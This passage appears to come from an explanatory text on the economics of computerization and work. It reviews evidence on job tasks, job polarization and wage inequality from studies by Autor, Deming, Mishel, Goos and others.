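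The economists then compared industries that computerized quickly with those that did so slowly. They measured growth in computer use from 1984 and 1997 surveys that asked people whether they used a computer directly at work. The table shows the difference in task change, in centiles per decade, associated with computer use growing 10 percentage points per decade faster. Asterisks mark estimates statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

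| Task measure | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic | +0.7 | +0.9* | +1.4* | +1.2* |
| Interactive | +0.8 | +1.1 | +1.7* | +1.5* |
| Routine mental | −0.4 | −1.1* | −1.4* | −1.8* |
| Routine physical | +0.4 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −2.5* |

The 1960s column provides a check on the results. If computers caused the changes in tasks, industries that later computerized should not have been changing in the same way before computers arrived. None of the estimates for that decade is statistically significant, which Autor and colleagues call reassuring. This is more reassuring for routine tasks than for analytic and interactive ones, where the 1960s estimates are nearly as large as those for the 1970s and well within each other's margins of error. Some of the industries that later bought computers may already have been moving toward analytic and interactive work.

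The paper also reports that computers "explain" nearly all of the average change in tasks. In the 1990s, analytic work grew by 2.45 centiles per decade in the average industry. The fitted line implies growth of only 0.07 centiles in an industry whose computer use did not grow, and the economists attribute the difference to computers. Yet growth in computer use accounts for just 4 percent of the variation among industries in that decade. The two results are compatible because computer use grew almost everywhere, so a modest slope can account for a large average change. The share attributed to computers would also include the effect of anything else that rose alongside them.

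Investment in general could also explain the shift in tasks, since a firm that buys computers may be replacing all its equipment. The national accounts record each sector's spending on computers and on other capital from 1960 on, so the economists could separate the two. Industries that spent more on computers per worker moved away from both kinds of routine task and toward interactive tasks. The estimate for analytic tasks is also positive, but imprecise. Spending on other capital made little difference to the mix of tasks.

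### People with the same schooling and jobs with the same name

All of these results are compatible with skill-biased technological change. If computerizing industries hired more graduates for some other reason, and graduates do analytic and interactive work in any industry, the change in tasks would only reflect the change in schooling. To test this explanation, Autor and colleagues split the workers in each industry into four education groups and looked for changes in tasks within each group between 1980 and 1998.

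The clearest changes were among people whose education ended with high school. Where computer use grew 10 percentage points per decade faster, their routine mental work fell by an extra 2.8 centiles per decade and their routine physical work by 2.6, while their interactive work rose by 1.3. The pattern was similar for people with some college. For college graduates and high school dropouts, the estimates have the expected signs but are not statistically significant. College graduates already did about as little routine work as anyone, so they had little room to change. The economists are less sure about the dropouts, and suggest that they may have lacked the skills to move to other tasks.

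Ninety-two percent of the decline in routine mental work that computers account for took place within education groups. The within-group share of the change is 78 percent for interactive work, slightly over 100 percent for routine physical work, and only 24 percent for analytic work. Industries that computerized got most of their extra analytic work by employing more educated people, roughly as the older theory predicts. For the other three measures, schooling is a poor substitute for information about tasks. Autor and colleagues also suggest that the change in tasks came before the rise in schooling. Their figures are consistent with that order but do not establish it, since both changes are measured over the same 18 years.

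The analysis so far holds each occupation's task scores fixed, which is implausible for an occupation such as secretary. In 1976 the Labor Department's career handbook described secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers so that their employers could work on more important matters. The 2000 edition describes them as training new staff, doing research on the internet and taking on work that managers and professionals used to do. A count of secretaries would miss this change because the job title stayed the same.

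To see whether secretaries were typical, the economists compared the 1977 and 1991 scores of 470 occupations. Where computer use grew 10 points per decade faster, routine mental work fell by an extra 1.8 centiles per decade, while interactive work rose by an extra 0.6 and analytic work by an extra 0.3, though the analytic result is significant only at the looser 10 percent level. Routine physical work showed no relationship with the growth in computer use. Adjusting for changes in the education or sex of an occupation's workers barely affects these estimates.

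The Labor Department's examiners re-evaluated occupations covering 73 percent of employment, and chose them partly because they expected the content to have changed. In their comparison, Autor and colleagues treated every other occupation as unchanged. If those occupations also changed, and their changes did not cancel out, the true change was larger than they estimated.

### From tasks to demand for graduates

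A fall of nine centiles is hard to relate to the rise in graduates' pay, so Autor and colleagues translated changes in tasks into demand for graduates, whom they defined as in the two-group model. They first estimated how the graduate share of employment varied with task content, across industries in 1980 and across occupations in 1984. They multiplied these estimates by the later changes in tasks to get the implied growth in graduate employment. They then compared this with the growth in demand for graduates in the two-group model, using an elasticity of substitution of 1.4.

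Their figures give quite different answers depending on which changes in tasks one counts. Growth rates here refer to demand for graduates relative to other workers and are in log points per year, which are close to percentages.

| Period | Changes in tasks counted | Demand growth they imply | Demand growth in two-group model | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–98 | Shifts among occupations predicted from computer investment | 0.76 | 3.86 | 20% |
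| 1980–98 | Shifts among occupations predicted from computer use | 1.39 | 3.81 | 36% |
| 1980–98 | The same, plus predicted changes within occupations | 2.29 | 3.81 | 60% |
| 1980–98 | All observed changes, among and within occupations | 1.51 | 3.81 | 40% |

The paper's calculations yield a share of 60 percent only for 1980 to 1998, although its abstract gives the period as 1970 to 1998. For the longer period, the body of the paper gives 20 to 25 percent, excluding changes within occupations, which the economists could measure only from 1977. In a 2001 draft, Autor and colleagues had put the share at 30 to 40 percent for 1970 to 1998, with most of the effect after 1980. The draft's figure and the later 60 percent are not directly comparable, because the draft used raw scores instead of centiles and its figure covers a longer period.

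In the last two rows of the table, the task changes predicted from computer use imply faster growth in demand for graduates than the task changes that took place. Nearly all of the gap comes from changes within occupations. Growth in computer use predicts that analytic work within occupations should have risen by 0.5 centiles per decade, but it fell by 0.4. The observed changes within occupations combined added nothing to demand for graduates. Either some other force offset the effect of computers, or the estimates overstate that effect. A cautious reader would put more weight on the 36 and 40 percent figures than on the 60 percent figure.

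Autor and colleagues call the exercise "primarily illustrative." It treats computers as an outside cause, although in their theory an industry decides jointly whether to buy computers and how to reorganize tasks. It also assumes that employers keep the same ratio of graduates to tasks however much graduates cost, an elasticity of zero, and then compares the result with a benchmark that uses 1.4. If the benchmark also assumes an elasticity of zero, the share for 1980 to 1998 rises to about 90 percent.

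### Problems with the scores

Choosing five scales out of 44 involved judgment, and other scales might have given different results. To test this, Autor and colleagues combined each of their scales with three related ones, using a statistical method that gives most weight to what the four have in common, and repeated the comparison of industries.

The general pattern held, but parts of it weakened. With the combined measure, the link between computers and routine mental work is significant only in the 1990s. The link with interactive work becomes significant in the 1960s, with an estimate as large as those for the 1980s and 1990s. This result damages the claim about interactive work in particular, because computers cannot have caused a change that came before them. The evidence on routine physical work became stronger and is significant in all three later decades. Autor and colleagues prefer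 their original scales, which they consider closer to the theory's meaning, but they concede that "variable choice does matter."

Finger dexterity is the most doubtful of the five measures, because nonroutine work can require it too. The scale for routine mental work matches the theory better, since the Labor Department's examples for it include operating a billing machine and checking voter lists against official records. Finger dexterity also has weaker results, with no significant link to computers across industries until the 1990s and none within occupations. The *Dictionary* alone isn't enough to tell whether computers had little effect on routine physical work before then or the scale is just a bad measure of it.

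Centiles put the scores on a common scale, but they still measure rank rather than quantity. A move from the 50th to the 55th centile need not involve the same change in work as a move from the 90th to the 95th, yet an average treats the two as equal. Autor and colleagues got similar results from the raw scores, so the direction of the changes is believable, but their size is uncertain. The scores also do not measure shares of working time. The average of all five task scores rose from 50 in 1960 to 52.5 in 1980, which would be impossible if more of one task always meant less of another.

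The *Dictionary* also sampled relatively few service jobs, even though services were growing at the time. The Labor Department has since replaced it with an online database, the Occupational Information Network, or O\*NET, now the standard source on the content of American occupations. Autor and colleagues judged O\*NET more up to date but unsuitable for tracking change over time.

In a 2015 draft of *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, the economist David Deming measured routine work with two O\*NET questions, which cover how automated the job is and how important it is to repeat the same physical or mental activities. The automation question brings back the circularity that the *Dictionary*'s scales were meant to avoid, since a job's routine score then depends partly on whether machines already do some of the work. The repetition question measures frequency, which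 is not what makes a task routine in the theory.

On this measure, engineers, software developers, financial managers and airline pilots fall in the more routine half of occupations. Deming found that between 2000 and 2012 employment in this half declined in occupations as high as the 80th percentile of the education ranking, whereas the losses in the 1980s were in low-skilled production work. Computers may have been taking over more advanced tasks. But few people would call a software developer's work routine by the 2003 definition, so part of the pattern could come from how the measure classifies occupations.

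### Asking workers what they do

Surveys of workers avoid some of these problems because workers describe their own jobs and the survey can be repeated. The best early data came from West Germany. In *Technical change, job tasks, and rising educational demands*, Spitz-Oener (2006) used four waves of a survey of German workers, from the late 1970s to the late 1990s, and sorted the activities they reported into the same five categories as the 2003 paper.

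Spitz-Oener found that German occupations required more complex skills by the end of the period than in 1979, with the greatest change in occupations that computerized quickly. Computers replaced repetitive mental and physical work, and their use was associated with more analytic and interactive work. Changes in the content of occupations account for about 36 percent of the rise in the workforce's education over the period.

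This evidence is important support for the theory because it comes from a different country and does not depend on American examiners' decisions about which jobs to revisit. It also supports the claim that work changed within occupations, where the American evidence was weakest. But it is still a correlation, and occupations that computerized quickly may have differed in other ways that also made their work more complex.

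In *Putting Tasks to the Test*, Autor and Handel (2013) surveyed a representative sample of US workers about the analytic, routine and manual tasks in their jobs. The answers varied a great deal within occupations, and were related to pay both within and between occupations. The *Dictionary* would give two bookkeepers identical scores even if one spent the day entering invoices and the other advising clients, but the survey results suggest that such differences are reflected in wages.

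A link between tasks and pay within an occupation does not mean that changing a worker's tasks would change the worker's pay. In the models, people choose tasks by comparative advantage, so those who do analytic work tend to be good at it, and employers might pay them more anyway. Autor and Handel built this sorting into their framework and drew two predictions from it about how tasks and wages should be related. They found what they call "qualified empirical support" for both. Their survey also covers a single period, so it can show how much the older data miss but not how American jobs had changed.

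### Reading the help-wanted pages

Old newspapers preserve job advertisements that employers wrote while hiring, so researchers can study past work without relying on people's memories. *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2017) analyzed about 4.2 million advertisements that appeared in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe* between 1960 and 2000.

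The scanned newspaper text was full of spelling errors and did not mark where one advertisement ended and the next began. After separating the advertisements, the economists matched each one to an occupation using a language-processing model that treats words as similar if they tend to appear near the same other words. For example, the model rates "RN coordinator" as most similar to "registered nurse supervisor," a title that O\*NET already assigns to an occupation. To measure tasks, they counted words from Spitz-Oener's five categories, along with their synonyms.

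Words for routine mental tasks fell from 1.01 per thousand words of job advertising in the early 1960s to 0.57 in the late 1990s, and words for routine physical tasks fell even more steeply. Words for interactive tasks rose from 3.36 to 5.83 per thousand. All three changes are in the direction the theory predicts, and the evidence comes from a source independent of the Labor Department's examiners.

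Using the advertisements, Atalay and colleagues also find that changes within occupations contributed at least as much to the decline in routine work as shifts of employment between occupations. In the *Dictionary*, changes within occupations account for only about 40 percent of the decline in routine mental work between 1980 and 1998, and about a tenth of the rise in interactive work. An incomplete revision of the *Dictionary* would produce such a shortfall. Most later American studies, including those that use an index of routine work to compare local labor markets, nevertheless give each occupation a single fixed score, so they cannot detect a large part of the change.

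The difference matters for pay. Between 1960 and 2000, the ratio of earnings at the 90th percentile to earnings at the 10th rose by 42 log points, or about 52 percent, among men working full time. Atalay and colleagues estimated that changes in the tasks of men's jobs would have produced 23 of the 42 points if the pay attached to each task had stayed the same, with 14 from the decline in routine physical work and 9 from the growth in interactive work. When they held the content of every occupation fixed, the estimate fell to 4 points. In a separate model, in which workers choose occupations according to their skills, changes in the demand for tasks account for 22 points.

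These calculations measure changes in tasks, not their cause, so they would come out the same if trade or new styles of management, rather than computers, had removed the routine work. Employers also write advertisements to attract applicants, so more frequent mentions of teamwork may reflect a change in wording rather than in the job. The advertisements come from only three newspapers in two large cities, so they don't cover the whole country. However, Atalay and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the advertisements resembles the one in the census, and that their task measures agree with O\*NET's across occupations. This makes it less likely that the results are due to peculiarities of the source.

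### Social skills and the interpersonal half of abstract work

Economists who merged analytic and interactive tasks into a single abstract category assumed that the two rise and fall together. This mattered little for the years up to 1998, when both were growing, but over a longer period their trends diverged. In the published version of his study of social skills, Deming reports that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labor force between 1980 and 2012. Jobs that required much mathematics but less social interaction, including many in science and engineering, shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and wages grew especially strongly in jobs that required both.

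Deming's explanation treats social skill as whatever reduces the time that teammates spend coordinating. Suppose two consultants each have to produce a report with a financial model and a presentation. One needs two hours for a model and six for a presentation, and the other needs six hours for a model and two for a presentation. Working alone, each spends eight hours. If one builds both models and the other prepares both presentations, each spends four hours, plus the time it takes to explain their work to each other. If explaining takes an hour each, they still save three hours apiece, but if it takes five, they are better off working alone.

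Workers gain most from trading tasks when their abilities differ widely from task to task, which Deming argues is typical of nonroutine work. Trading also benefits people more if they produce more in each hour it saves, so social and cognitive skills raise each other's value. In Deming's argument, computers take over routine work and push people toward jobs that require coordination. He points to case studies of firms that reorganized around flexible teams as they adopted information technology, but the employment figures do not show that computers are the cause.

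Deming (2017) tested whether employers had come to pay more for social skills by comparing two groups of Americans whom government surveys had followed from youth. One group was working in the mid-1980s and 1990s, the other in the 2000s. Deming used comparable measures of skill for both groups and found that the payoff to social skills was much greater in the later one. This is better evidence than a count of jobs because it is based on the abilities of individual people rather than the scores of their occupations.

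Deming expects machines to stay out of this work because of Polanyi's paradox again, since people read one another's intentions without knowing how they do it. The 2015 draft cited chatbots' poor imitation of human conversation as a sign of how far computers had to go. Chatbots have since improved, which weakens that part of the argument but does not affect the findings for 1980 to 2012.

Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, later used the same two surveys and found that the increase in the payoff to social skills went largely to people with a college education, and much less to those with only a high school education. Yet jobs that require social skills grew at every level of pay, according to Deming's draft. A high school graduate who moved from filing records to dealing with customers may therefore have made the change the theory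 predicts without earning much more.

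## Evidence from national employment and wage statistics

If computers replace people in routine tasks, and most routine tasks are in middle-paid jobs, those jobs should shrink as a share of national employment while lower- and higher-paid jobs grow. Economists can check this with statistics on occupations and pay, without scoring the tasks in each job. Most use the same kind of chart, and much of the dispute over the theory is about how to read it.

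### How to build a polarization chart

Autor and Dorn drew the standard graph of polarization in the United States between 1980 and 2005. They ranked occupations by their average hourly wage in 1980, from lowest to highest, and divided the ranking into 100 groups, each with 1 percent of the hours that Americans worked that year. They kept the same groups for 2005 and plotted the change in each group's share of hours as a smooth curve. A second curve shows the change in each group's average pay after inflation. Employment polarization appears as a U in the first curve, and wage polarization as a U in the second.

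The employment curve shows changes in each occupation's share of employment, not in its number of jobs. Suppose an economy has 20 cleaners, 50 clerks and 30 managers, and later has 30 cleaners, 52 clerks and 48 managers. The clerks' share falls from 50 to 40 percent even though there are two more clerks. Because shares add up to 100 percent, a loss in the middle means a gain elsewhere. If the whole gain goes to managers, the curve slopes upward, as the older theory of skill-biased change predicts. It is U-shaped only if the lowest-paid jobs do better than the middle.

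The chart also ranks occupations instead of people. A chef at an expensive restaurant counts as low-paid if most cooks are.

### The American pattern from 1980 to 2005

Both of Autor and Dorn's curves are roughly U-shaped. The growth at the bottom came largely from service occupations, such as food preparation, cleaning, security and home health care. Autor and Dorn exclude police officers and firefighters, who earn much more. The share of hours worked in service occupations rose from 9.9 percent in 1980 to 12.9 percent in 2005, and from 12.9 to 19.8 percent among workers with at most a high school education. Real hourly pay for service workers without a college education grew by about 12 percent, much more than pay in other low-skill occupations.

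To see how much service jobs mattered, Autor and Dorn recalculated the employment curve with these jobs held at their 1980 share, giving service workers in 2005 less weight and everyone else more. They also recalculated the wage curve with service pay fixed at its 1980 level. Much of the upturn at the low end disappears, so an explanation of polarization at the bottom has to account for service jobs in particular. The calculation identifies which jobs produced the upturn but not the cause, since the result would be the same if an aging population or more working mothers, rather than computers, had increased the demand for services.

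A 25-year curve also combines decades that differed greatly. Autor, Katz and Kearney found that in the 1980s, employment growth was weakest in low-skill occupations and strongest in high-skill ones. In the 1990s, the employment shares of roughly the lowest-skill tenth and the highest-skill quarter of occupations grew, while the shares of occupations in between fell.

The trend in wage inequality changed at about the same time. Economists measure inequality in the lower half of the wage distribution by the gap between the median wage and the 10th percentile (the 50/10 gap), and in the upper half by the gap between the 90th percentile and the median (the 90/50 gap). Both gaps widened in the 1980s. From about 1987 the 50/10 gap stopped growing and then narrowed somewhat, while the 90/50 gap kept widening. A shift in labor demand toward both ends of the wage scale could produce this pattern.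 The 1990s fit the theory best, because employment and wages both seemed to polarize in that decade.

### Disputes over timing

In *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality* (2002), David Card and John DiNardo questioned whether the rise in wage inequality matched the timing of the spread of computers. Inequality rose fastest in the early 1980s, when few workplaces had personal computers, and more slowly in the 1990s, when computers were spreading widely. Card and DiNardo noted that the real value of the minimum wage fell sharply in the 1980s, and that the rise in inequality closely followed this fall.

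Autor, Katz and Kearney replied in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2008) that the early burst and later pause in inequality growth came mostly from the lower half of the wage distribution, where the minimum wage matters most. The upper half widened more steadily. Among men, for example, the 90/50 gap grew by 10.7 log points in the 1980s and 8.4 in the 1990s, according to figures in Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013), *Don't Blame the Robots*. A falling minimum wage can hardly explain why well-paid men pulled away from men in the middle. Autor, Katz and Kearney therefore accept Card and DiNardo's explanation for part of the change in the lower half but attribute the widening of the upper half to technology, although a steady trend could have other steady causes.

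Mishel and colleagues, who wrote for two left-leaning research institutes in Washington, argue that the decline of middle-wage occupations cannot explain an increase in wage inequality that began only around 1979. These occupations' share of employment has been falling since at least 1950, including in decades when wage inequality fell.

The long decline in middle-paid jobs is less of a problem for the theory when different kinds of middle-paid work are examined separately. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) traces occupations back to 1880. Clerical and administrative jobs grew rapidly between 1940 and 1970, but since 1990 secretarial, billing and similar office jobs have fallen by more than half as a share of employment. A chart that puts factory workers and clerks in the same middle group hides this reversal, which is what one would expect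 if office machines first increased the need for clerks and computers then reduced it.

Deming and colleagues measure what they call churn by adding up the changes in employment share, up or down, across about 20 groups of occupations. For instance, the fall in sales jobs from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022 added 1.7 points to the total. By this measure, the computer-era years from 1990 to 2017 were the calmest since 1880, and the three decades after 1940, when workers were still leaving farms and railroads, were the most turbulent. Churn includes only shifts between broad groups, so it misses changes in the tasks of people who kept the same job title.

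### Did low-paid work really grow?

The bottom of the U depends on a fairly small change in employment, so it is sensitive to how statisticians classify jobs. The census revised its list of occupations between 1990 and 2000. Researchers who compare the two years have to match old codes to new ones, and a poor match can look like a change in employment.

Mishel and colleagues estimated the error using the Current Population Survey, which switched to the new codes in 2003. With Autor and Dorn's matching scheme, the service share jumped by about 1 percentage point between 2002 and 2003, although employment patterns rarely shift that fast. The jump is as large as all the growth in service jobs that the census data show for the 1990s. Lawrence Katz and Robert Margo, who used a different matching scheme, found a slight decline in service jobs in that decade.

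After correcting for the break, Mishel and colleagues estimate that service occupations' share of employment rose by 2.1 percentage points between 1979 and 2007, mostly after 2000. Other low-wage occupations lost share, so the total for all low-wage occupations went from 21.1 percent in 1979 to 19.7 percent in 1999 and 20.0 percent in 2007. The correction seriously weakens the case for routine-biased technological change in the 1990s, because it removes much of the growth in low-wage jobs during the decade when wages at the bottom were catching up.

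The rise from 12.9 to 19.8 percent in the share of less educated workers holding service jobs has another weakness as evidence, because the group was shrinking. Suppose 58 of every 100 workers have at most a high school education, and 8 of those 58, or 14 percent, hold service jobs. If the group shrinks to 39 and the same 8 people stay in service jobs, the share rises to 21 percent with no new service jobs. The group actually shrank from 58.4 percent of workers in 1979 to 38.9 percent in 2007, and Mishel and colleagues consider this the main reason for the rise.

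Autor and Dorn's own figures allow a larger role for growth in services. The service share of everyone's hours rose by 30 percent, from 9.9 to 12.9 percent. If the share among less educated workers had risen by the same proportion, it would have reached 16.8 percent, more than halfway to the 19.8 percent it actually reached. But the change in codes probably inflated the 30 percent figure, which comes from census data.

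In *Is Employment Polarization Informative About Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?* (2019), Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn grouped workers by their own hourly wages rather than by occupation, using wage bands with fixed real limits. They found that since 1973 the share of workers in the middle has fallen, but the share at the top has grown strongly and the share at the bottom has declined slightly. When they grouped workers by occupation instead, they found growth in low-wage occupations only between 2002 and 2012, and attributed the apparent growth before that to changes in occupation codes.

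Wage bands and occupations measure different things, however. A cleaner who gets a large enough raise moves into a higher band while doing the same work. A decline in the lowest band therefore shows that fewer people earn very little, but not necessarily that fewer people work in cleaning, cooking and caring. Since the theory concerns tasks, occupations are the better unit for testing it, provided the occupation codes are consistent.

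Part of the disagreement is about what "polarization" means. Employment polarization usually means that low-paid jobs grow relative to middle-paid ones, which can happen even if the low-paid share of all employment is flat. In the corrected figures, the share of Americans in middle-paid jobs shrank and most of the lost share went to high-paid jobs, while the low-paid share stayed roughly flat until about 2000. Mishel and colleagues call this "occupational upgrading." This pattern fits the part of the theory about routine work well enough, but it gives much less support to the idea that computers pushed large numbers of people into low-paid services before 2000.

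### How much occupations explain about wages

Mishel and colleagues mainly object that the mix of jobs explains little about pay. They take no strong position on whether computers changed that mix. They divided workers in the Current Population Survey into more than 250 occupations and found that occupation accounted for 33 percent of the rise in the variance of men's wages between 1989 and 2000 and 17 percent between 2000 and 2007. For women, the figures were 6 and 10 percent. Most of the growth in wage inequality therefore occurred among people in the same occupation. Acemoglu and Autor had reported in 2011 that occupations were becoming more important for explaining wages, so the two sides disagree about the trend as well as how to interpret it.

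Mishel and colleagues also estimated how the wage gaps would have changed if the mix of occupations had stayed the same. The last column below shows how much of each change they attribute to shifts in that mix, in log points.

| Workers | Gap | Period | Change in gap | Due to mix of occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50/10 | 1980s | +4.4 | −3.1 |
| Women | 50/10 | 1980s | +25.5 | +2.0 |
| Women | 50/10 | 1990s | −5.5 | +0.7 |
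| Women | 50/10 | 2000s | +4.9 | +4.4 |
| Men | 90/50 | 1980s | +10.7 | +0.8 |
| Men | 90/50 | 1990s | +8.4 | +1.0 |
| Women | 90/50 | 1990s | +8.0 | +3.4 |

The third row fits the theory least well. Shifts among women's occupations slightly widened the gap between the bottom and the middle in the 1990s, whereas polarization was supposed to explain why that gap narrowed.

Rising demand alone does not easily explain pay in service jobs either. Nearly all of the growth in pay came in the late 1990s, when the service share of employment was flat. After 2000, that share grew while pay fell. From 1979 to 2007, service wages rose by 3.9 percent, while the median wage rose by 7.8 percent. As Autor and Dorn found, service workers still did better than other low-paid workers.

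Supporters of the theory can reasonably reply that the mix of occupations captures only part of what it predicts. Cheaper computing should also change the tasks within an occupation and the pay for each task, and newspaper job advertisements suggest that changes within occupations were at least as large as shifts between them. Such changes would show up in these calculations as inequality among people with the same job title.

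The other reply is that average pay in an occupation depends on who remains in it. Suppose three clerks earn $15, $20 and $25 an hour. Software takes over some of their work, each clerk's pay rate falls by 10 percent, and the two lower-paid clerks leave. Average pay rises from $20 to $22.50, even though the remaining clerk earns less than before. Conversely, displaced workers can crowd into service jobs and hold down pay there, which would account for the pattern after 2000.

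If, as these replies imply, average pay in a shrinking occupation can either rise or fall, the national wage curve cannot refute the theory, and a U-shaped curve is only weak evidence for it. Studies that follow the same workers over time can separate changes in pay rates from changes in who holds the job.

### Computers or offshoring? The European comparison

National data can show which jobs shrank and roughly when, which is enough to rule out causes that came too late but not to separate causes that operated at the same time. Besides computers, Autor lists trade, the movement of production abroad, weaker unions, a lower minimum wage, tax policy and the changing supply of graduates as causes in the United States. These causes also reinforce each other. Better communications technology makes it easier to manage a factory overseas, foreign competition reduces employment at unionized plants,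 and weaker unions bargain for less. Because of these interactions, even a perfect measure of each cause would not make it possible to assign computers a separate share of the result.

Goos, Manning and Salomons compared occupations across 16 Western European countries, whose unions and minimum wages differ. They divided 21 occupations into the eight highest-paid, nine in the middle and the four lowest-paid. They found that between 1993 and 2006, the lowest-paid group's share of hours worked grew relative to the middle group's in every country, and the highest-paid group's did so everywhere except Portugal. Office clerks, who are in the middle group, fell from 12 to about 10 percent of hours worked. The trend continued through 2010, and it does not depend on whether the comparison starts or ends in a recession.

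To explain the trend, they gave each occupation two scores. The score for routine work comes from the American *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and has become the standard index of routine task intensity:

$$RTI = \ln R - \ln A - \ln M$$

*R*, *A* and *M* are an occupation's scores for routine, abstract and manual tasks, so the index is high when routine tasks are important and the other two are not. The offshoring score comes from a survey in which trained coders judged whether a person abroad could do the work. Goos and colleagues checked it against 415 news reports of European companies that had moved work abroad, such as an Austrian factory that sent its car seatbelt production to the Czech Republic and Poland. Occupations that the coders had rated as easy to move did move more often.

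An occupation's scores for routine work and offshorability have a correlation of 0.46. Many jobs that a computer could do could also be done by a foreign worker, which makes the two causes hard to separate. But the overlap is far from complete. Engineers, for example, rank high for offshorability although little of their work is routine. Goos and colleagues compared such occupations and concluded that routine-biased technology was the most important factor behind the changes in employment and that offshoring played a smaller role. Differences in wage-setting institutions explained little of the change.

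Their model also accounts for how sales change when prices fall. They borrow an example from Paul Krugman, in which every hamburger needs one bun and one patty. Suppose 10 people make buns, 10 make patties, and a new machine halves the labor in each patty. If sales stayed the same, 5 patty-makers would lose their jobs. But hamburgers become cheaper, and if people buy 20 percent more of them, the industry needs 12 bun-makers and 6 patty-makers, so 2 jobs disappear instead of 5. In the European data, this effect made polarization milder than it would otherwise have been, because the products of industries with a lot of routine work became cheaper and sold more.

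The European results are the best reason to think that American policy or occupation codes don't fully explain polarization. How much of it was due to technology and how much to offshoring is less certain, because that split relies on American job descriptions from the 1970s, which the economists matched to European occupations through a series of conversion tables. Computers also made offshoring easier, so some of the jobs that moved to the Czech Republic may have moved because of technology.

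### What changed after 2000

Employment shares in the highest-paid US occupations stopped growing in the early 2000s. Between 2000 and 2007, shares grew in roughly the lowest-paid 30 percent of occupations and hardly changed in the rest. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States*, Mishel notes that Autor's 2014 paper found that wages, by contrast, grew most among the highest-paid workers and fell among the lowest-paid tenth.

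In *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (2016), Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argue that demand for mental work rose strongly until about 2000 and then declined, even though the supply of graduates kept growing. Graduates took less skilled jobs, pushing less educated workers into still less skilled jobs or out of work altogether. In their model, mental work builds up a stock of new technology, much as construction workers build a factory. An economy needs many engineers and managers while it installs computers and redesigns work around them, and fewer once it only has to maintain the system.

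This account reverses the theory's prediction about abstract tasks, at least for a time, and explains growth in low-paid jobs without any new automation of middle-paid ones. Consistent with this account, investment in software and information-processing equipment peaked at nearly 4.5 percent of national output in 2000 and fell steeply when the dot-com bubble burst. But it later recovered to more than 4 percent, and high-paid employment recovered too. If there was a reversal, it looks more like a long pause than a permanent decline in demand for mental work.

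Deming and colleagues, by contrast, find that employment was strongly polarized between 2000 and 2010, with large gains in both low-paid and high-paid occupations. The choice of years may explain much of the difference, since their period includes the recession that began at the end of 2007, which hit construction and manufacturing hard. How one describes the whole decade therefore depends on whether one counts the recession as part of the trend. Deming and colleagues also use three broad pay groups instead of a detailed ranking.

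The two accounts are consistent on more recent years. Polarization weakened between 2010 and 2016 and then stopped. Between 2016 and 2022, the employment shares of low-paid and middle-paid occupations each fell by about 2 percentage points, and the share of high-paid occupations rose by slightly more than 4. The share of workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which had shrunk in the 2000s, grew from 6.5 percent in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024, mostly in computer occupations. Office jobs continued to decline.

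The low-wage side of the U has largely disappeared. Service jobs stopped gaining share in the early 2010s, and by 2024 most kinds, apart from health support, had returned to about their 2004 share of employment. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5 to 5.7 percent of employment between 2013 and 2023, a loss of 850,000 jobs while the economy added 19 million. Deming and colleagues link the decline in retail to online shopping and to the software that online retailers use to predict demand. Selling in person was not obviously routine work, but online stores reduced the need for it without using machines to do what a salesperson does. These trends began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so chatbots cannot have started them.

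Service jobs may have stopped growing because their workers became more expensive. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that pay rose fastest for low earners after the pandemic, which undid roughly a third of the increase since 1980 in the gap between the 90th and 10th pay percentiles. Young workers without a college education gained most, especially if they changed employers, and low-wage workers gained more in states where labor was scarcer. They conclude that employers had to compete harder for these workers.

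Pay at the bottom caught up with the middle, as it would under wage polarization, but employment in low-paid services was flat or falling. Higher demand for manual tasks would have raised both pay and employment. Anyone who looked only at wages could have mistaken a shortage of workers for an effect of technology.

Faster pay growth for low earners also helped hold down the college wage premium, although the premium had already stopped rising before the pandemic. Katz calculates that rising returns to education explain only 33 percent of the growth in wage inequality between 2000 and 2023. Inequality has narrowed modestly over the past decade but is still high by historical standards.

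The narrowing may not last. According to Revelio Labs' *The Wage Divide is Widening Again and AI May Be to Blame* (2025), the top quarter of salaries grew by more than 30 percent between January 2023 and late 2025, and the bottom quarter by 10 percent. The company relies heavily on job postings, which show the pay offered to new staff, and that pay can shift when different employers start hiring. Demand for low-wage workers also fell during 2024 and 2025, so the gap may have widened simply because employers no longer had to compete for them.

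## Evidence from comparing local labor markets

Computer prices fell across the United States at the same time, but places differed in how much of their work computers could do. If cheaper computers caused routine jobs to decline and service jobs to grow, both changes should have been larger in places that started with more routine work.

Autor and colleagues used the same logic in 2003 to compare industries. Comparing places has the advantage of showing where employment grows as well as where it shrinks, because a clerk who leaves an insurance office for a restaurant job drops out of the insurance industry's figures but usually stays in the city's.

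Autor and Dorn made this comparison in the 2013 paper that introduced their goods-and-services model. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are clusters of counties with strong commuting ties, and followed them from 1980 to 2005. They also extended the model to many regions that trade goods with each other but produce their own services, since services such as haircuts have to be provided locally. In this version, graduates move to wherever they earn most, while less educated workers stay where they are. As computers get cheaper, employers in a region with a lot of routine work should buy more of them, and the region should lose more routine jobs, shift more of its less educated workers into services and attract graduates.

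### Scoring occupations and places

Autor and Dorn started from the same index of routine task intensity as the European study, with task scores that run from 0 to 10. Two invented occupations show how it works:

| Occupation | Routine | Manual | Abstract | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice clerk | 8 | 1 | 2 | ln 8 − ln 1 − ln 2 = 1.39 |
| Hotel cleaner | 3 | 6 | 1 | ln 3 − ln 6 − ln 1 = −0.69 |

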